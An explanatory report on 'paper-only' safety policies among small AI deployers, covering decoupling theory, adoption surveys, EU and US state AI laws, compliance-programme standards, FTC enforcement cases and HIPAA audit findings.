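# Detecting paper-only safety policies among small AI deployers

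## What is a paper-only safety policy, and who are the small deployers?

A safety policy is a written statement of what an organisation does to prevent harm. A *control* is an action or mechanism meant to prevent, catch or correct a particular harm, such as a filter on a chatbot or a second signature on a payment. A policy is *paper-only* if the controls it describes do not exist or do not operate. Hospitals, factories and defence contractors have written safety policies for decades, and inspectors keep finding some that describe work nobody does. A paper-only policy can result from deceit, neglect or a shortage of money. The term covers all three because the person the control should have protected is equally exposed in each case.

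Small firms that build on artificial intelligence now write safety policies too. Most of them buy access to a model from a *model provider*, the firm that makes it, and build something on top. A firm that uses an AI system in its own product, service or decisions is a *deployer*. Statistical offices define "small" differently, with cutoffs at five, ten, 20 or 250 employees, and the figures below use each office's own cutoff.

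### One promise and the work behind it

A hypothetical firm of 12 people sells a customer support chatbot built on a model it bought. People write to it about late bills and lost parcels, and occasionally someone writes that they want to die. The firm's policy therefore includes the sentence "A trained person reviews every conversation flagged for self-harm within one hour."

For that sentence to be true, several things have to happen in order. A filter, supplied by the model provider or built by the firm, has to mark the message. The mark has to set off an alert, and the alert has to reach somebody who is awake. That person must be trained, must read the conversation within the hour, and must have some power to act on it, such as by taking over the chat. All of this together is the control. The firm should also keep a *record*, a dated trace showing when the filter marked the message, when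 the reviewer opened it, and what the reviewer decided. A customer who asks the firm about safety will usually get the policy, but not the control or the record.

The promise is also expensive to keep, though copying it into a document takes only a minute. A week has 168 hours, so continuous cover at 40 hours per person takes a little over four people, a third of this firm. An on-call rota is much cheaper, but someone still has to be available at night and on weekends.

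### Four firms with the same sentence

Four firms could publish this sentence word for word and be in quite different positions.

In one case of a paper-only policy, nobody ever built the control the policy describes, so there is no filter and no rota. The founder copied the description from a template after a large customer sent a security questionnaire.

In another, the control ran for some months and then lapsed. The colleague with the training may have left, and the alerts now go to a mailbox that nobody opens. Or the model provider may have changed the format of its safety flags, and the firm's alert stopped firing. Nobody thought to change the policy because the firm never decided to drop the control.

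A third firm does exactly what it promised, and it does not help. The reviewer opens every flagged conversation within 40 minutes, but the filter is a short list of English phrases and misses most of the people in danger. Every word of the policy is true. Auditors would separate two checks here. A *design test* asks whether a control, if carried out as written, would meet its purpose, and this one fails. An *operating test* asks whether the firm carried the control out over a period of time, and this one passes. By the definition above the policy is not paper-only, though that is small comfort to the user. (A reviewer who clicks "reviewed" without reading is a different matter. That firm has a perfect record of a control that does not operate, and its policy is paper-only.)

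The last firm has a working control but keeps no record of it. One of the founders gets the alerts on a phone, reads each conversation, and calls the customer when one looks serious. This is not a paper-only policy, because the stated control exists and operates. But the firm has no log to show an inspector, and neither does the firm that never built anything, so an inspector who treats a missing record as a missing control will wrongly accuse this firm.

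Small firms probably do a lot of work that they don't record. Records are useful mainly to people who weren't present when the work was done, and in a firm of 12 nearly everyone was. The person who would write the log is also doing the review and two other jobs. The direct evidence is thin, but it supports this expectation. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, worked inside an AI start-up with about ten people in development and related roles. They drew 14 requirements from the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, and took them to the team in a workshop. The developers' current work already met some of the requirements, although nobody had thought of it as governance. This is only one firm, and it has two management-system certificates, so it is probably more used to paperwork than most.

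### Why paper and practice separate

Organisation theorists call the separation of formal policies from daily work *decoupling*. The idea goes back to *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), which noted that researchers who observed organisations kept finding broken rules and decisions that nobody had carried out. These findings conflicted with the usual theory that organisations have departments, rules and procedures because these coordinate the work.

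Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations adopt many structures because society regards them as proper. A firm with the expected policies and offices gains legitimacy, and with it resources, whether or not the structures help with the work. When a general rule doesn't suit a particular job, following it strictly makes the firm less efficient, but dropping it would damage the firm's legitimacy. So the firm keeps the rule on paper and lets its staff do what the work requires. This arrangement survives only if nobody inspects it closely, so Meyer and Rowan expected such organisations to minimise inspection or make it ceremonial. They thought outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards would accept this and take credentials at face value.

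They called the confidence that sustains this arrangement "in no way fraudulent", because people who believe in the institution often work hard behind the scenes to make things work. If this is right, an inspector can find a paper-only policy in an organization where nobody is lying.

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied what happens when the rule is a legal one. Her 1992 article, as Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* recounts, concerned American civil rights law, which banned discrimination without clearly defining it. Employers had to work out what the word meant and measure their own compliance. They responded with grievance procedures, anti-discrimination policies and equal-opportunity offices, some of which had no real authority. These were *symbolic structures*, which signalled attention to the law whatever they did in practice. Edelman also claimed that the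 courts then learned from the employers. Once every respectable firm had a grievance procedure, having one began to look like obeying the law. *When organizations rule*, by Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, calls this process legal endogeneity.

Statistical evidence supports the last step. Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, analysed a representative sample of federal employment discrimination opinions from the 35 years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Employers were much more likely to win when judges reasoned from the mere presence of such structures without asking whether they were adequate. This result calls for some caution, since a judge writes the opinion after reaching a decision and may cite the policy to justify a conclusion reached on other grounds. Still, the earlier work had found that judges relied on structures especially when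 they had to infer something they could not observe, such as an employer's motive. Someone overseeing a chatbot firm from a distance has to make similar inferences.

### The duller explanation

This explanation may be too sophisticated for a firm of 12 people. The rival explanation is that small firms lack the staff, knowledge and money to follow their written policies.

British data on cybersecurity fit this well. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, found that 21% of micro businesses (those with fewer than ten staff) had a formal incident response plan, compared with 76% of large businesses. Only 12% of micro businesses reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers, compared with 48% of large ones, and a deployer's most important supplier is its model provider. Data from the ONS, Britain's national statistics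 office, offer weaker support. Firms named cost and lack of expertise among the reasons they had delayed adopting AI, but the complaint about expertise was most marked among firms with 100 to 249 employees, and it concerned adopting AI, not controlling it.

Shortage alone, though, should leave firms with no policy at all, as the incident-plan figures show. For a firm to have a policy without a control, somebody must also want the document, such as a customer with a questionnaire, an insurer, a certifier or a regulator. Many firms probably write the policy because outsiders ask for it, then lack the resources to put the control in place.

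They do lead to different predictions about what an inspector would find at the chatbot firm. These predictions are extrapolations, because neither Meyer and Rowan nor Edelman wrote about inspecting a business this small.

Under decoupling, a firm's documents should be polished and similar to its competitors', because they all copied the same accepted form. Staff should describe the review process with sincere confidence. The firm should have hardly any data on whether the process works, such as response times or missed cases, because that data would expose the gap between policy and practice. Its backups and billing, which it needs for itself, should work well. In Edelman's version, there may also be a safety officer who cannot switch the chatbot off, and the inspector will be tempted to accept the job title as proof.

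If a firm lacks the means to follow its policy, it should fall short everywhere, even on things the owner badly wants, such as reliable backups. Its self-harm review may run only during office hours. The owner will probably admit the shortfall when asked. If the firm is given a cheap alert tool or a shared on-call service, the control should start to run, whereas a decoupled firm given the same help might produce a nicer document.

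That last difference is the most telling one, but an inspector cannot see it on a single visit, because an empty log fits either explanation. For the smallest firms, lack of means seems the better first guess. Meyer and Rowan's leading examples were schools and hospitals, where professionals work out of managers' sight, whereas little work is hidden from a founder who answers the support tickets.

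### Decoupling in AI governance

Recent work has applied these ideas to AI, but most of it is still theoretical. In *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, Frimpong (2026) goes further than Meyer and Rowan and proposes that more regulation may leave organisations with less control over their AI systems. In this account, committees multiply and split authority, visible structures grow without power behind them, control passes to outside vendors, and eventually nobody can act. Frimpong does not test the hypothesis, and parts of it fit small deployers better than others. A 12-person firm has no rival departments to split authority between, but the point about vendors applies fully, because the firm is responsible for a model that it can neither inspect nor stop from changing.

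Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi (2026), in *Governing at Machine Speed*, describe an "attestation deficit" in which organisations have AI policies but cannot produce auditable evidence that they enforce them. They propose software that would enforce the rules and write the log in one step, but they have not yet tried it in practice. Their supporting figures come from other people's surveys, mostly of larger organisations. The term is useful, but it covers two different firms described above, the one that never built its control and the one that never wrote anything down. Automatic logging would help only the second, because the first has no control to log.

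The observational evidence comes mainly from the start-up that Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos studied. It was certified under ISO 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, which means it had processes for governing AI. Certification did not by itself make developers aware of what the AI Act would require of each product. When asked to rank the requirements, the team favoured those that helped users or their own development work, and regarded those that existed for verification as box-ticking. This looks like an early stage of decoupling, and it helps explain the missing logs, since developers saw the least point in keeping records. The evidence is limited because Jarvers was the firm's own AI governance officer, although an outside researcher helped run the workshop. The firm's products also fell outside the Act's high-risk categories, so the team was ranking duties that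 did not yet bind it.

### How many small firms use AI, and how many have a policy

Official surveys put AI use among the smallest firms at roughly a fifth to a quarter. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), with data running to early May, reports that under 20% of firms with four or fewer employees used AI, compared with 37% of those with at least 250. Poleg, in *AI adoption by firm size*, charts the same survey to August and finds little change, with roughly one-fifth of the smallest firms using AI. British rates are higher. In June 2026, the ONS recorded 28% of businesses with up to nine employees using at least one AI technology, compared with 49% of those with 250 or more.

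Private surveys report much higher figures. In Goldman Sachs' *AI Presents a Major Opportunity for Small Businesses* (2026), 76% of small businesses said they used AI, but only 14% had fully built it into their core operations. The ONS attributes such differences partly to question wording, since executives are more likely to say yes when asked whether the firm uses any AI than when asked about particular uses. Firms are also unaware of some AI use by their workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of American firms used AI in a business function around the turn of the year, while workers used it for their tasks in 23% of firms, sometimes without formal adoption.

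These figures overstate the number of deployers whose failures could hurt a customer, because they include businesses that only use AI for tasks like tidying up emails. Two rough calculations give closer estimates. Among British businesses with up to nine staff that use AI, about 31% told the ONS that they used it to provide or personalise products or services, which is roughly 9% of all businesses that size. In Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026), 19.2% of businesses of all sizes had used AI in the past year, and 28.2% of those had used virtual agents or chatbots. That is about one business in 18, though some of those chatbots will serve only staff.

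The data on written policies are poor. The only direct figure for small firms comes from a vendor, HR Partner. Its 2026 report, *The State of AI in Small Business HR*, surveyed small and medium businesses in the United States, Britain and Australia and found that 80% of human resources teams used AI and 23% had a formal policy. Those policies belong to HR teams and may have little to do with a public-facing product. The nearest official figure, from DSIT, is that 24% of British businesses using, adopting or considering AI had cybersecurity practices or processes to manage its risks. These need not be written down, and they don't cover harms such as a missed suicide threat.

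Both numbers are close to a quarter, but they measure different things, so the agreement is probably a coincidence. Still, if the true figure is anywhere near that, most small firms that use AI have no policy on it and so cannot have a paper-only one. The firms that could are the minority that wrote a policy down, plus any that made a safety promise in a contract or on a sales page without thinking of it as a policy.

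## What does the law ask of small deployers, and does it credit the document or the practice?

Almost no AI law would require the 12-person chatbot firm to write its sentence about self-harm. The laws that apply to small deployers mostly cover decisions about jobs, loans and housing, or chatbots that people use for companionship. A support bot for late bills usually falls outside both. The firm faces legal risk if it makes a safety promise anyway and the promise is false.

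Firms that do fall under the main laws face these duties, as they stood in early December 2026:

| Law | Start | What the firm must write | What it must do | Relief for small firms | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Logs; for some deployers, a fundamental rights assessment | Follow the provider's instructions, appoint a competent overseer, monitor, report serious incidents | Lower maximum fines | National market surveillance authorities |
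| Colorado SB 26-189 | 1 January 2027 | Notices, explanations of adverse decisions, records | Offer human review and a way to correct data | None | Attorney general |
| California automated-decision rules | 1 January 2027 | Notices, a risk assessment | Offer an opt-out or a human appeal, with exceptions | Exemption below three thresholds | State privacy agency, attorney general |
| California SB 243, companion chatbots | 1 January 2026, with some duties from July 2027 | A published self-harm protocol, annual reports | Tell users the bot is AI, refer users in crisis to help | None by size | Injured users, through the courts |
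| Texas HB 149 | 1 January 2026 | Nothing routine, outside health care | Avoid a short list of intentional harms | None | Attorney general |

### Europe postponed its deployer duties

The EU AI Act attaches its heaviest duties to *high-risk* systems, such as those that sort job applicants or score borrowers. Most of these duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for uses listed in an annex to the Act, and the delay covers the sections that contain the deployer's duties. For AI built into regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to another law firm, VdA.

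Once the duties apply, they will concern conduct more than documents. Under Article 26, a deployer must use the system according to the provider's instructions, monitor it and report serious incidents. It must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and keep any of the system's automatic logs that it controls for at least six months. A written policy alone satisfies none of these duties. The main document required is an assessment of effects on fundamental rights, which only some deployers must write, including public bodies and firms that score credit.

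Small deployers are not exempt, but their maximum fines are lower. The maximum for breaching deployer duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and a small or medium-sized firm faces whichever is lower. For a firm with a turnover of €1 million, that is €30,000. The same firm could be fined up to 1% of turnover, or €10,000, for giving an authority false or misleading information, which is a third of the maximum for breaching the duties themselves. The national authorities that enforce the Act can demand documents and make unannounced visits.

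A firm that builds a chatbot on a bought model and sells it under its own name is a deployer in the sense used here, but the Act classes it as the *provider* of an AI system and its customers as the deployers. If the chatbot is not high-risk, the firm's main duty under the Act is to make sure people know they are talking to a machine. The Act would not require the firm to have a self-harm reviewer, either in its written policy or in practice.

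AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, lists new bans, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The bans cover use as well as sale, so they apply directly to deployers.

### Colorado swapped a written programme for notices and human review

Colorado's 2024 AI law would have been the clearest American test of mandatory safety paperwork. It required deployers of high-risk systems to maintain a risk management policy and programme and to write impact assessments. It excused many deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees from that paperwork if they did not train the system on their own data.

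The Colorado AI Act never took effect. A federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026), and the governor signed a replacement on 14 May. The replacement drops procedural duties, including impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). It also drops the exemption for small deployers, though it requires much less overall. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending challenge by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

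The Colorado General Assembly's new text, *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers technology that materially influences decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services. A deployer must tell people beforehand that it uses such technology. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain it in plain language, including the technology's role. The person can then ask how to correct wrong data and can ask for "meaningful human review".

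The definition of that review distinguishes a practice from a document unusually well. The reviewer must have authority to change the decision, be trained, consider the available primary evidence, and not "default to the system output". A job title satisfies none of these conditions, so the definition guards against appointing a safety officer who has no authority to change decisions. A breach will be harder to prove, because a reviewer who upholds every score may be rubber-stamping them or may be agreeing with a system that was right each time, and only the evidence in each case can settle which. The deployer also owes the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and a firm with no money will cite that limit.

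Colorado requires deployers to keep records "reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance" for three years. A small lender whose owner carefully reconsiders every refused loan but keeps no record of doing so would therefore break the law, even though the control works.

The statute does give weight to a document in one place. It excludes chatbots that answer questions or make recommendations if an acceptable use policy forbids using their output in a covered decision. Someone can write that policy in five minutes, but the exclusion does not apply if anyone markets, configures or intends the chatbot for such decisions. A firm that sells a "hiring assistant" therefore cannot qualify just by adding the policy to its terms.

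Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. If a cure seems possible, the firm gets notice and 60 days to fix the violation before any enforcement action, so a paper-only firm can build the missing control after the state has caught it. The attorney general can skip the cure period for knowing or repeated violations, so a founder who never noticed that the reviewer had left is more likely to get it than one who knew there had never been a reviewer. The cure provision expires in 2030.

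The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need another 0.4 of a full-time employee. That is about 16 extra staff hours a week, shared across all the state's deployers. The department has other consumer protection staff, but there is little reason to expect from this funding that many small firms will receive a visit.

The detailed rules were still in draft in October. Under the August version, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a deployer could not explain a refusal by pointing to its "internal standards or policies" and would have to give the actual reasons. A revised draft of 6 October kept the January start. The attorney general had promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), commenting on the October draft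 for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, reasonably objected that the promise binds nobody and leaves the key words undefined. The promise still suggests that careless paper-only programmes will not be the first targets.

### California excuses most small firms, but a human on paper doesn't count

California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day. They apply only to firms that meet at least one of three thresholds in the state's privacy law. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, puts these at roughly $28 million in annual revenue, personal information on 100,000 consumers or households a year, or more than half of revenue from selling or sharing personal information. A 12-person firm will rarely reach the revenue threshold, but one with a popular app could pass 100,000 people quite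 easily.

California's rules apply only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so a firm can claim to be outside them by saying that a person is in charge. Zweifel-Keegan sets out the state's three-part test for such claims. The person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. If that person exists only in the firm's policy, the rules still apply and the firm has probably ignored all of them.

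A covered firm must also write a risk assessment. It sends the state privacy agency a summary and a sworn attestation that it has completed the assessment, but submits the assessment itself only on request. The agency therefore usually relies on the firm's own account, though it can audit the firm with or without warning.

Hiring rules show how much the approach varies between states. According to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026), Illinois has banned the discriminatory use of AI in employment since January 2026, and its law covers employers with as few as one employee. That standard depends on the tool's effect, so having a policy does not satisfy it. New York City requires a published audit, but enforcement is weak. Connecticut will require notices from October 2027, and its courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases.

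### Chatbot laws come closest to the self-harm promise

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, is the closest thing in law to the chatbot firm's sentence. It covers *companion chatbots*, which keep up a humanlike relationship with a user. The operator may not let the chatbot engage with users unless the operator "maintains a protocol" for preventing suicide and self-harm content, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and must publish details of the protocol. The protocol must include referring users in crisis to a hotline or text line. According to Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025), the law applies to operators of any size with users in California, but it excludes bots that only answer customer support questions.

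A firm could argue that it "maintains" a protocol by keeping an up-to-date document, although the requirement to refer users to help makes that reading strained. Nobody inspects the protocol in advance. An earlier Assembly analysis shows that a July 2025 version of the bill would have required regular audits by an independent third party, but legislators removed that requirement before passage. That leaves lawsuits, so a court will learn whether the protocol worked only after someone has been hurt. Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* notes that users harmed by a violation can seek at least $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees.

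A year later, legislators returned to audits with SB 1119, which the governor signed on 10 September 2026. The law is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after exchanges with ChatGPT. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that operators must alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm by a minor. From July 2027, an operator must document a risk assessment before it releases a new companion chatbot and must submit to independent child safety audits of its compliance, according to the bill digest that CalMatters publishes. Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado* notes that the operator must also publish a child safety policy. Of the laws discussed here, this one most plainly requires both a public document and an independent check, which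 the operator pays for.

Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Seyfarth, a law firm, says the act targets general-purpose conversational services for consumers, so a narrow support bot may again fall outside it. Operators must create protocols for responding to suicide and self-harm. They must also report each year to the attorney general, including any metrics that office requires "to determine the efficacy and reliability of implemented safeguards" (the act, quoted in the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*).

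A duty to report results differs from a duty to have a protocol because an operator that never built the control has nothing to measure, though it could still invent the numbers. The August draft of the rules also defined an evidence-based method for measuring suicide risk as one that researchers had validated, including for *sensitivity* (the share of people at risk that it flags) and *specificity* (the share of people not at risk that it does not flag). A filter made of a short list of English phrases would almost certainly not meet that definition, even if the firm read its alerts promptly.

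### Defences for firms with a written programme

Some laws give a firm a defence when something goes wrong if it has a safety programme. The verbs in the law determine whether the firm must follow the programme or only have it in writing. If the document alone were enough, the law would give firms an incentive to write policies they don't follow.

Utah's 2025 law on mental-health chatbots is the strictest example. It gives a supplier a defence against certain claims if the supplier "created, maintained, and implemented" a written policy and filed it with the state. The policy must cover, among other things, the involvement of licensed therapists, testing before and after release, and the response to a user at acute risk. To use the defence, the supplier must also show that it "complied with all requirements of the filed policy" at the time of the alleged violation.

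Under this wording, a paper-only policy is no defence. The supplier bears the burden of proof, so a control that it follows but doesn't record may not help either. A supplier that promises a human response within one hour loses the defence if it takes two, but would have kept it by promising a response within a day. A well-advised supplier will therefore file the least ambitious policy that meets the statute's minimum requirements. That might be a good thing if modest promises are the ones small firms keep.

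Texas's HB 149 bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to do certain things, such as encourage self-harm or discriminate unlawfully. A defendant escapes liability if it discovers its own violation in one of several ways. One is an internal review process, provided the firm "substantially complies" with the generative AI profile of the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, or with another recognised framework. NIST's framework is a voluntary guide to identifying, measuring and managing AI risks.

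A firm can't use this defence with written policies alone, because it must have found the problem, and a review process that doesn't operate won't find one. The "substantially complies" requirement is weaker, because NIST issues no certificate and its framework describes outcomes to aim for without setting a pass mark. Two experts could disagree indefinitely about whether the same 12-person firm complies. The defence also matters less than its prominence suggests, since few small firms will be accused of *intending* to encourage self-harm.

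If the Texas attorney general investigates, much of what the office may demand is high-level descriptions of the system's purpose, its data, its known limitations and the firm's monitoring after release. This is close to a *desk review*, an inspection based only on documents the firm sends in. The attorney general can ask for other relevant documents, and a shrewd investigator would ask for the logs. Texas also gives the firm 60 days to cure a violation. The firm must then send a written statement, with supporting documents that show how it cured the violation, and must change its internal policies where necessary.

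Colorado's repealed law had a similar defence for firms that found and cured a violation and were "otherwise in compliance" with the NIST framework or ISO 42001. The replacement has none. Following a framework is still sound practice but is "no longer a codified legal defense" in Colorado, according to the vendor GLACIS (2026). Under the new statute, complying with it also does not excuse a breach of any other law.

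An older Ohio cybersecurity law could be a model for such a clause for small firms. Since 2018, a business there has had a defence against some data breach claims if it can show that it did "create, maintain, and comply with" a written security programme. How extensive the programme must be depends on the firm's size, its resources, the sensitivity of its data and the cost of the available tools. A small firm can therefore have a smaller programme, but it must still follow it to use the defence.

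### How prosecutors judge a compliance programme

American prosecutors have faced the same problem for decades in bribery and fraud cases. When deciding whether to charge a company and on what terms to settle, they consider its compliance programme. Under their manual, they should find out whether the programme is merely a "paper program".

The US Department of Justice (2024), in *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, organises the inquiry around three questions:

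- Is the programme well designed?
- Does it have the resources and authority to function effectively?
- Does it work in practice?

The question about design corresponds to an auditor's design test. Prosecutors look at whether the company identified its actual risks and fitted the programme to them, which copying a template does not achieve. The question about practice covers the operating test and also how the company investigated problems and whether it fixed their causes. The guidance accepts that misconduct can happen under a good programme.

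Prosecutors ask whether the people responsible for compliance have enough seniority, staff, independence and access to data. An underfunded compliance office at a large bank suggests that management never meant it to succeed, but underfunding is weaker evidence of this at the chatbot firm, where everything is underfunded. Under the guidance, prosecutors consider a company's size and circumstances and apply no fixed formula. They assess the programme both as it stood at the time of the offence and as it stands at the time of the charging decision, so later improvements carry some weight. The 2024 version of the guidance adds questions about AI, including how a company checks that its systems work as intended.

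The US Sentencing Guidelines, which federal judges consult when sentencing a convicted organisation, are more specific about small organisations. They require the same commitment as from a large organisation but allow "less formality and fewer resources". For example, the owner can run the compliance programme directly, staff meetings can serve as training, and managers can monitor by walking around and watching the work. Existing employees can also do the compliance tasks, and the firm can model its programme on that of a similar organisation.

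So a firm may copy a policy if it then follows it. The founder who reads every alert on a phone would do reasonably well under this standard, but Colorado's record-keeping duty would count against a lender who worked the same way. The two rules serve different purposes, since a judge at sentencing can hear witnesses about what a firm did, while an attorney general with only a fraction of one extra employee needs written records.

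An effective programme takes three points off the organisation's *culpability score*, the number that sets the range of the fine. The score starts at five, and reducing it to two lowers the range from 1–2 times the base fine to 0.4–0.8 times, a 60% reduction. Small organisations, which the Guidelines define here as those with fewer than 200 employees, may find this credit harder to get. If a senior person took part in the offence, condoned it or was wilfully ignorant of it, as will often be the case in a firm of 12, the judge presumes that the programme was not effective, and the organisation has to prove otherwise.

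In *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2022) reports that only 11 of the 4,946 organisations sentenced since 1992 received the credit. Almost 90% had no compliance programme. These figures are weak evidence of how many programmes work in general, because prosecutors may decline to charge companies with good ones, so those companies are missing from the count. They do suggest that a small firm should not write a programme in the hope of a lower fine.

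### Cases where the claim and the practice differed

For most small deployers, the most relevant law is consumer protection law, which is much older than any AI statute. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims by businesses of almost any size, and the states have similar laws. The FTC does not have to prove that the firm meant to deceive. A firm that publicly promises human review within an hour could therefore face action if it never set up the review or let it lapse.

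A firm that promises nothing makes no false claim, so a cautious founder may delete the promise instead of hiring the reviewer. The FTC can also act against unfair practices likely to cause substantial injury, even when a firm has promised nothing, but those cases are harder to prove.

DoNotPay, a small company that sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer", is the plainest case. That claim implied that its chatbot's output matched the work of a human lawyer. In a complaint announced in September 2024, the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether it did, and had not hired or retained lawyers to check the output's quality. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, to notify past subscribers and to stop claiming without evidence that its service performs like a real lawyer. It admitted no liability and said the complaint concerned a few hundred customers of services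 it had since discontinued.

Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's 2025 complaint, independent testing found it 53% accurate on general-purpose content, little better than a coin toss if half the texts are machine-written. The complaint alleged that the underlying model had been trained to classify academic writing, although Workado had advertised a much broader range of training material. Testers could check the accuracy claim by running the product and counting its correct answers. Workado paid nothing, but it agreed to make no further accuracy claims without reliable evidence, to keep that evidence, to email affected customers and to send the FTC compliance reports.

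The third case came from the attorney general of Texas and was about safety. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals an AI tool that summarised patients' conditions, and at least four major Texas hospitals used it. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" (how often the tool made up something serious) of less than one in 100,000. The attorney general investigated and announced in September 2024 that the figures were likely inaccurate. Under the settlement, Pieces has to explain what its metrics mean and how it calculates them, and to warn customers of known harmful uses. It paid no penalty, denied wrongdoing and maintained that it had represented its error rate accurately. The attorney general never published a competing figure, so outsiders cannot tell whether the advertised rate was wrong, or by how much.

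All three cases settled, so no court tested the evidence. They also concerned claims about how well a product performs. None involved a firm that promised a human reviewer and had none, which is harder to detect because customers can't see whether anyone reviews the alerts. The FTC has also narrowed its approach. In December 2025 it set aside an order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, after concluding that the complaint had not shown a violation. That complaint was based on what other people might do with the tool. The FTC can still act against a seller's own false claims if someone discovers that they are false.

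## How often do written policies fail to match practice?

Nobody has counted the paper-only policies among small AI deployers. The closest evidence comes from American health care, where the law requires written privacy and security programmes and a regulator once checked a random sample of them. Most of the organisations had posted their privacy notice properly online, but very few could show that they had assessed how patient records might leak. Reviewers of defence contractors, law firms and investment advisers have found similar gaps. Their methods differ too much to yield a single rate, and no rate from these fields could be safely applied to small AI deployers.

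### Health care: posting the notice and doing the work

HIPAA, the main US health-privacy law, binds health care providers, health plans and the contractors that handle patient data for them, such as billing companies. The Office for Civil Rights in HHS, the US health department, enforces it. In 2016 and 2017 the office audited 166 randomly selected organisations, nearly all of them providers or plans, and 41 of their contractors, also selected at random. It published the results in its *2016-2017 HIPAA Audits Industry Report* (2020). Half of the 166 were individual practitioners or practices, so many were probably small, though the office gave no results by size.

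Auditors rated each organisation from 1 to 5 on each duty. A 1 meant full compliance. A 2 meant that the organisation substantially met the criteria and had evidence of putting its policies into effect. A 3 meant that it had tried but had done too little or misunderstood the rule. A 4 meant negligible effort, and the office's example is policies "copied directly from an association template". A 5 meant no evidence of a serious attempt.

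The office randomly assigned 103 of the 166 to an audit of privacy and breach duties, and the other 63 to an audit of security duties:

| Duty | Organisations | Rated 1 or 2 | Rated 3 | Rated 4 | Rated 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post the privacy notice online | 103 | 75 | 4 | 6 | 15 |
| Tell patients about a data breach in time | 103 | 73 | 2 | 9 | 12 |
| Put the required content in the notice | 103 | 36 | 40 | 11 | 16 |
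| Give patients access to their records | 103 | 11 | 27 | 54 | 11 |
| Analyse security risks | 63 | 9 | 20 | 21 | 13 |
| Manage those risks | 63 | 4 | 15 | 28 | 16 |

(The first two rows fall short of 103 because the duty did not apply to a few organisations.)

Although 73% did well at posting the notice, only 14% did well at analysing risks and 6% at managing them. The contractors did about as badly on security, with only 7 of 41 (17%) rated 1 or 2 on risk analysis and 5 of 41 (12%) on risk management.

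The figures only partly support the idea that organisations do what outsiders can see and skip the rest. Patients can see whether they get their records when they ask, yet only 11 of 103 organisations did well on that duty. Posting a notice is visible, but it is also easy, because somebody only has to add a link to the home page once. Risk analysis takes more work, because the organisation has to find every place where it keeps electronic patient data, work out what could go wrong in each, and do it again when things change. The audits therefore can't separate the effect of visibility from the effect of effort.

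The two rows about the privacy notice can be compared more directly, because they concern the same document at the same organisations. Of the 103 organisations, 75 had posted the notice well, but only 36 had a notice with adequate content, and two met the content rules in full.

### What the auditors were sent, and what they could not see

Some organisations with weak files on risk analysis sent irrelevant papers, such as a document about pharmacy fraud or a page of staff signatures on a code of conduct. Others sent policy manuals from a template supplier, with no sign that anyone had adapted them or put them into practice. Many providers sent records of a security vendor's work but no risk analysis to explain why the vendor was doing it. Some assumed that a security product they had bought satisfied all the security rules. A chatbot firm could easily make the same mistake about its model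 provider's safety filter.

In a few cases, practice plainly did not match the written policy. Some organisations had included encryption in their plans but never implemented it, or took unreasonably long to do so. One had a sound risk management plan in 2013 and had not updated it since.

However, the ratings do not show how many policies existed only on paper. On risk management, 44 of 63 organisations got a 4 or a 5, but that group could include firms with a template nobody followed, firms with no policy, and firms that did the work but wrote nothing down. Honest confusion explains some of the other poor ratings, since 20 of the 56 organisations that replied to their draft results on risk analysis said they had misread the law or the request for documents.

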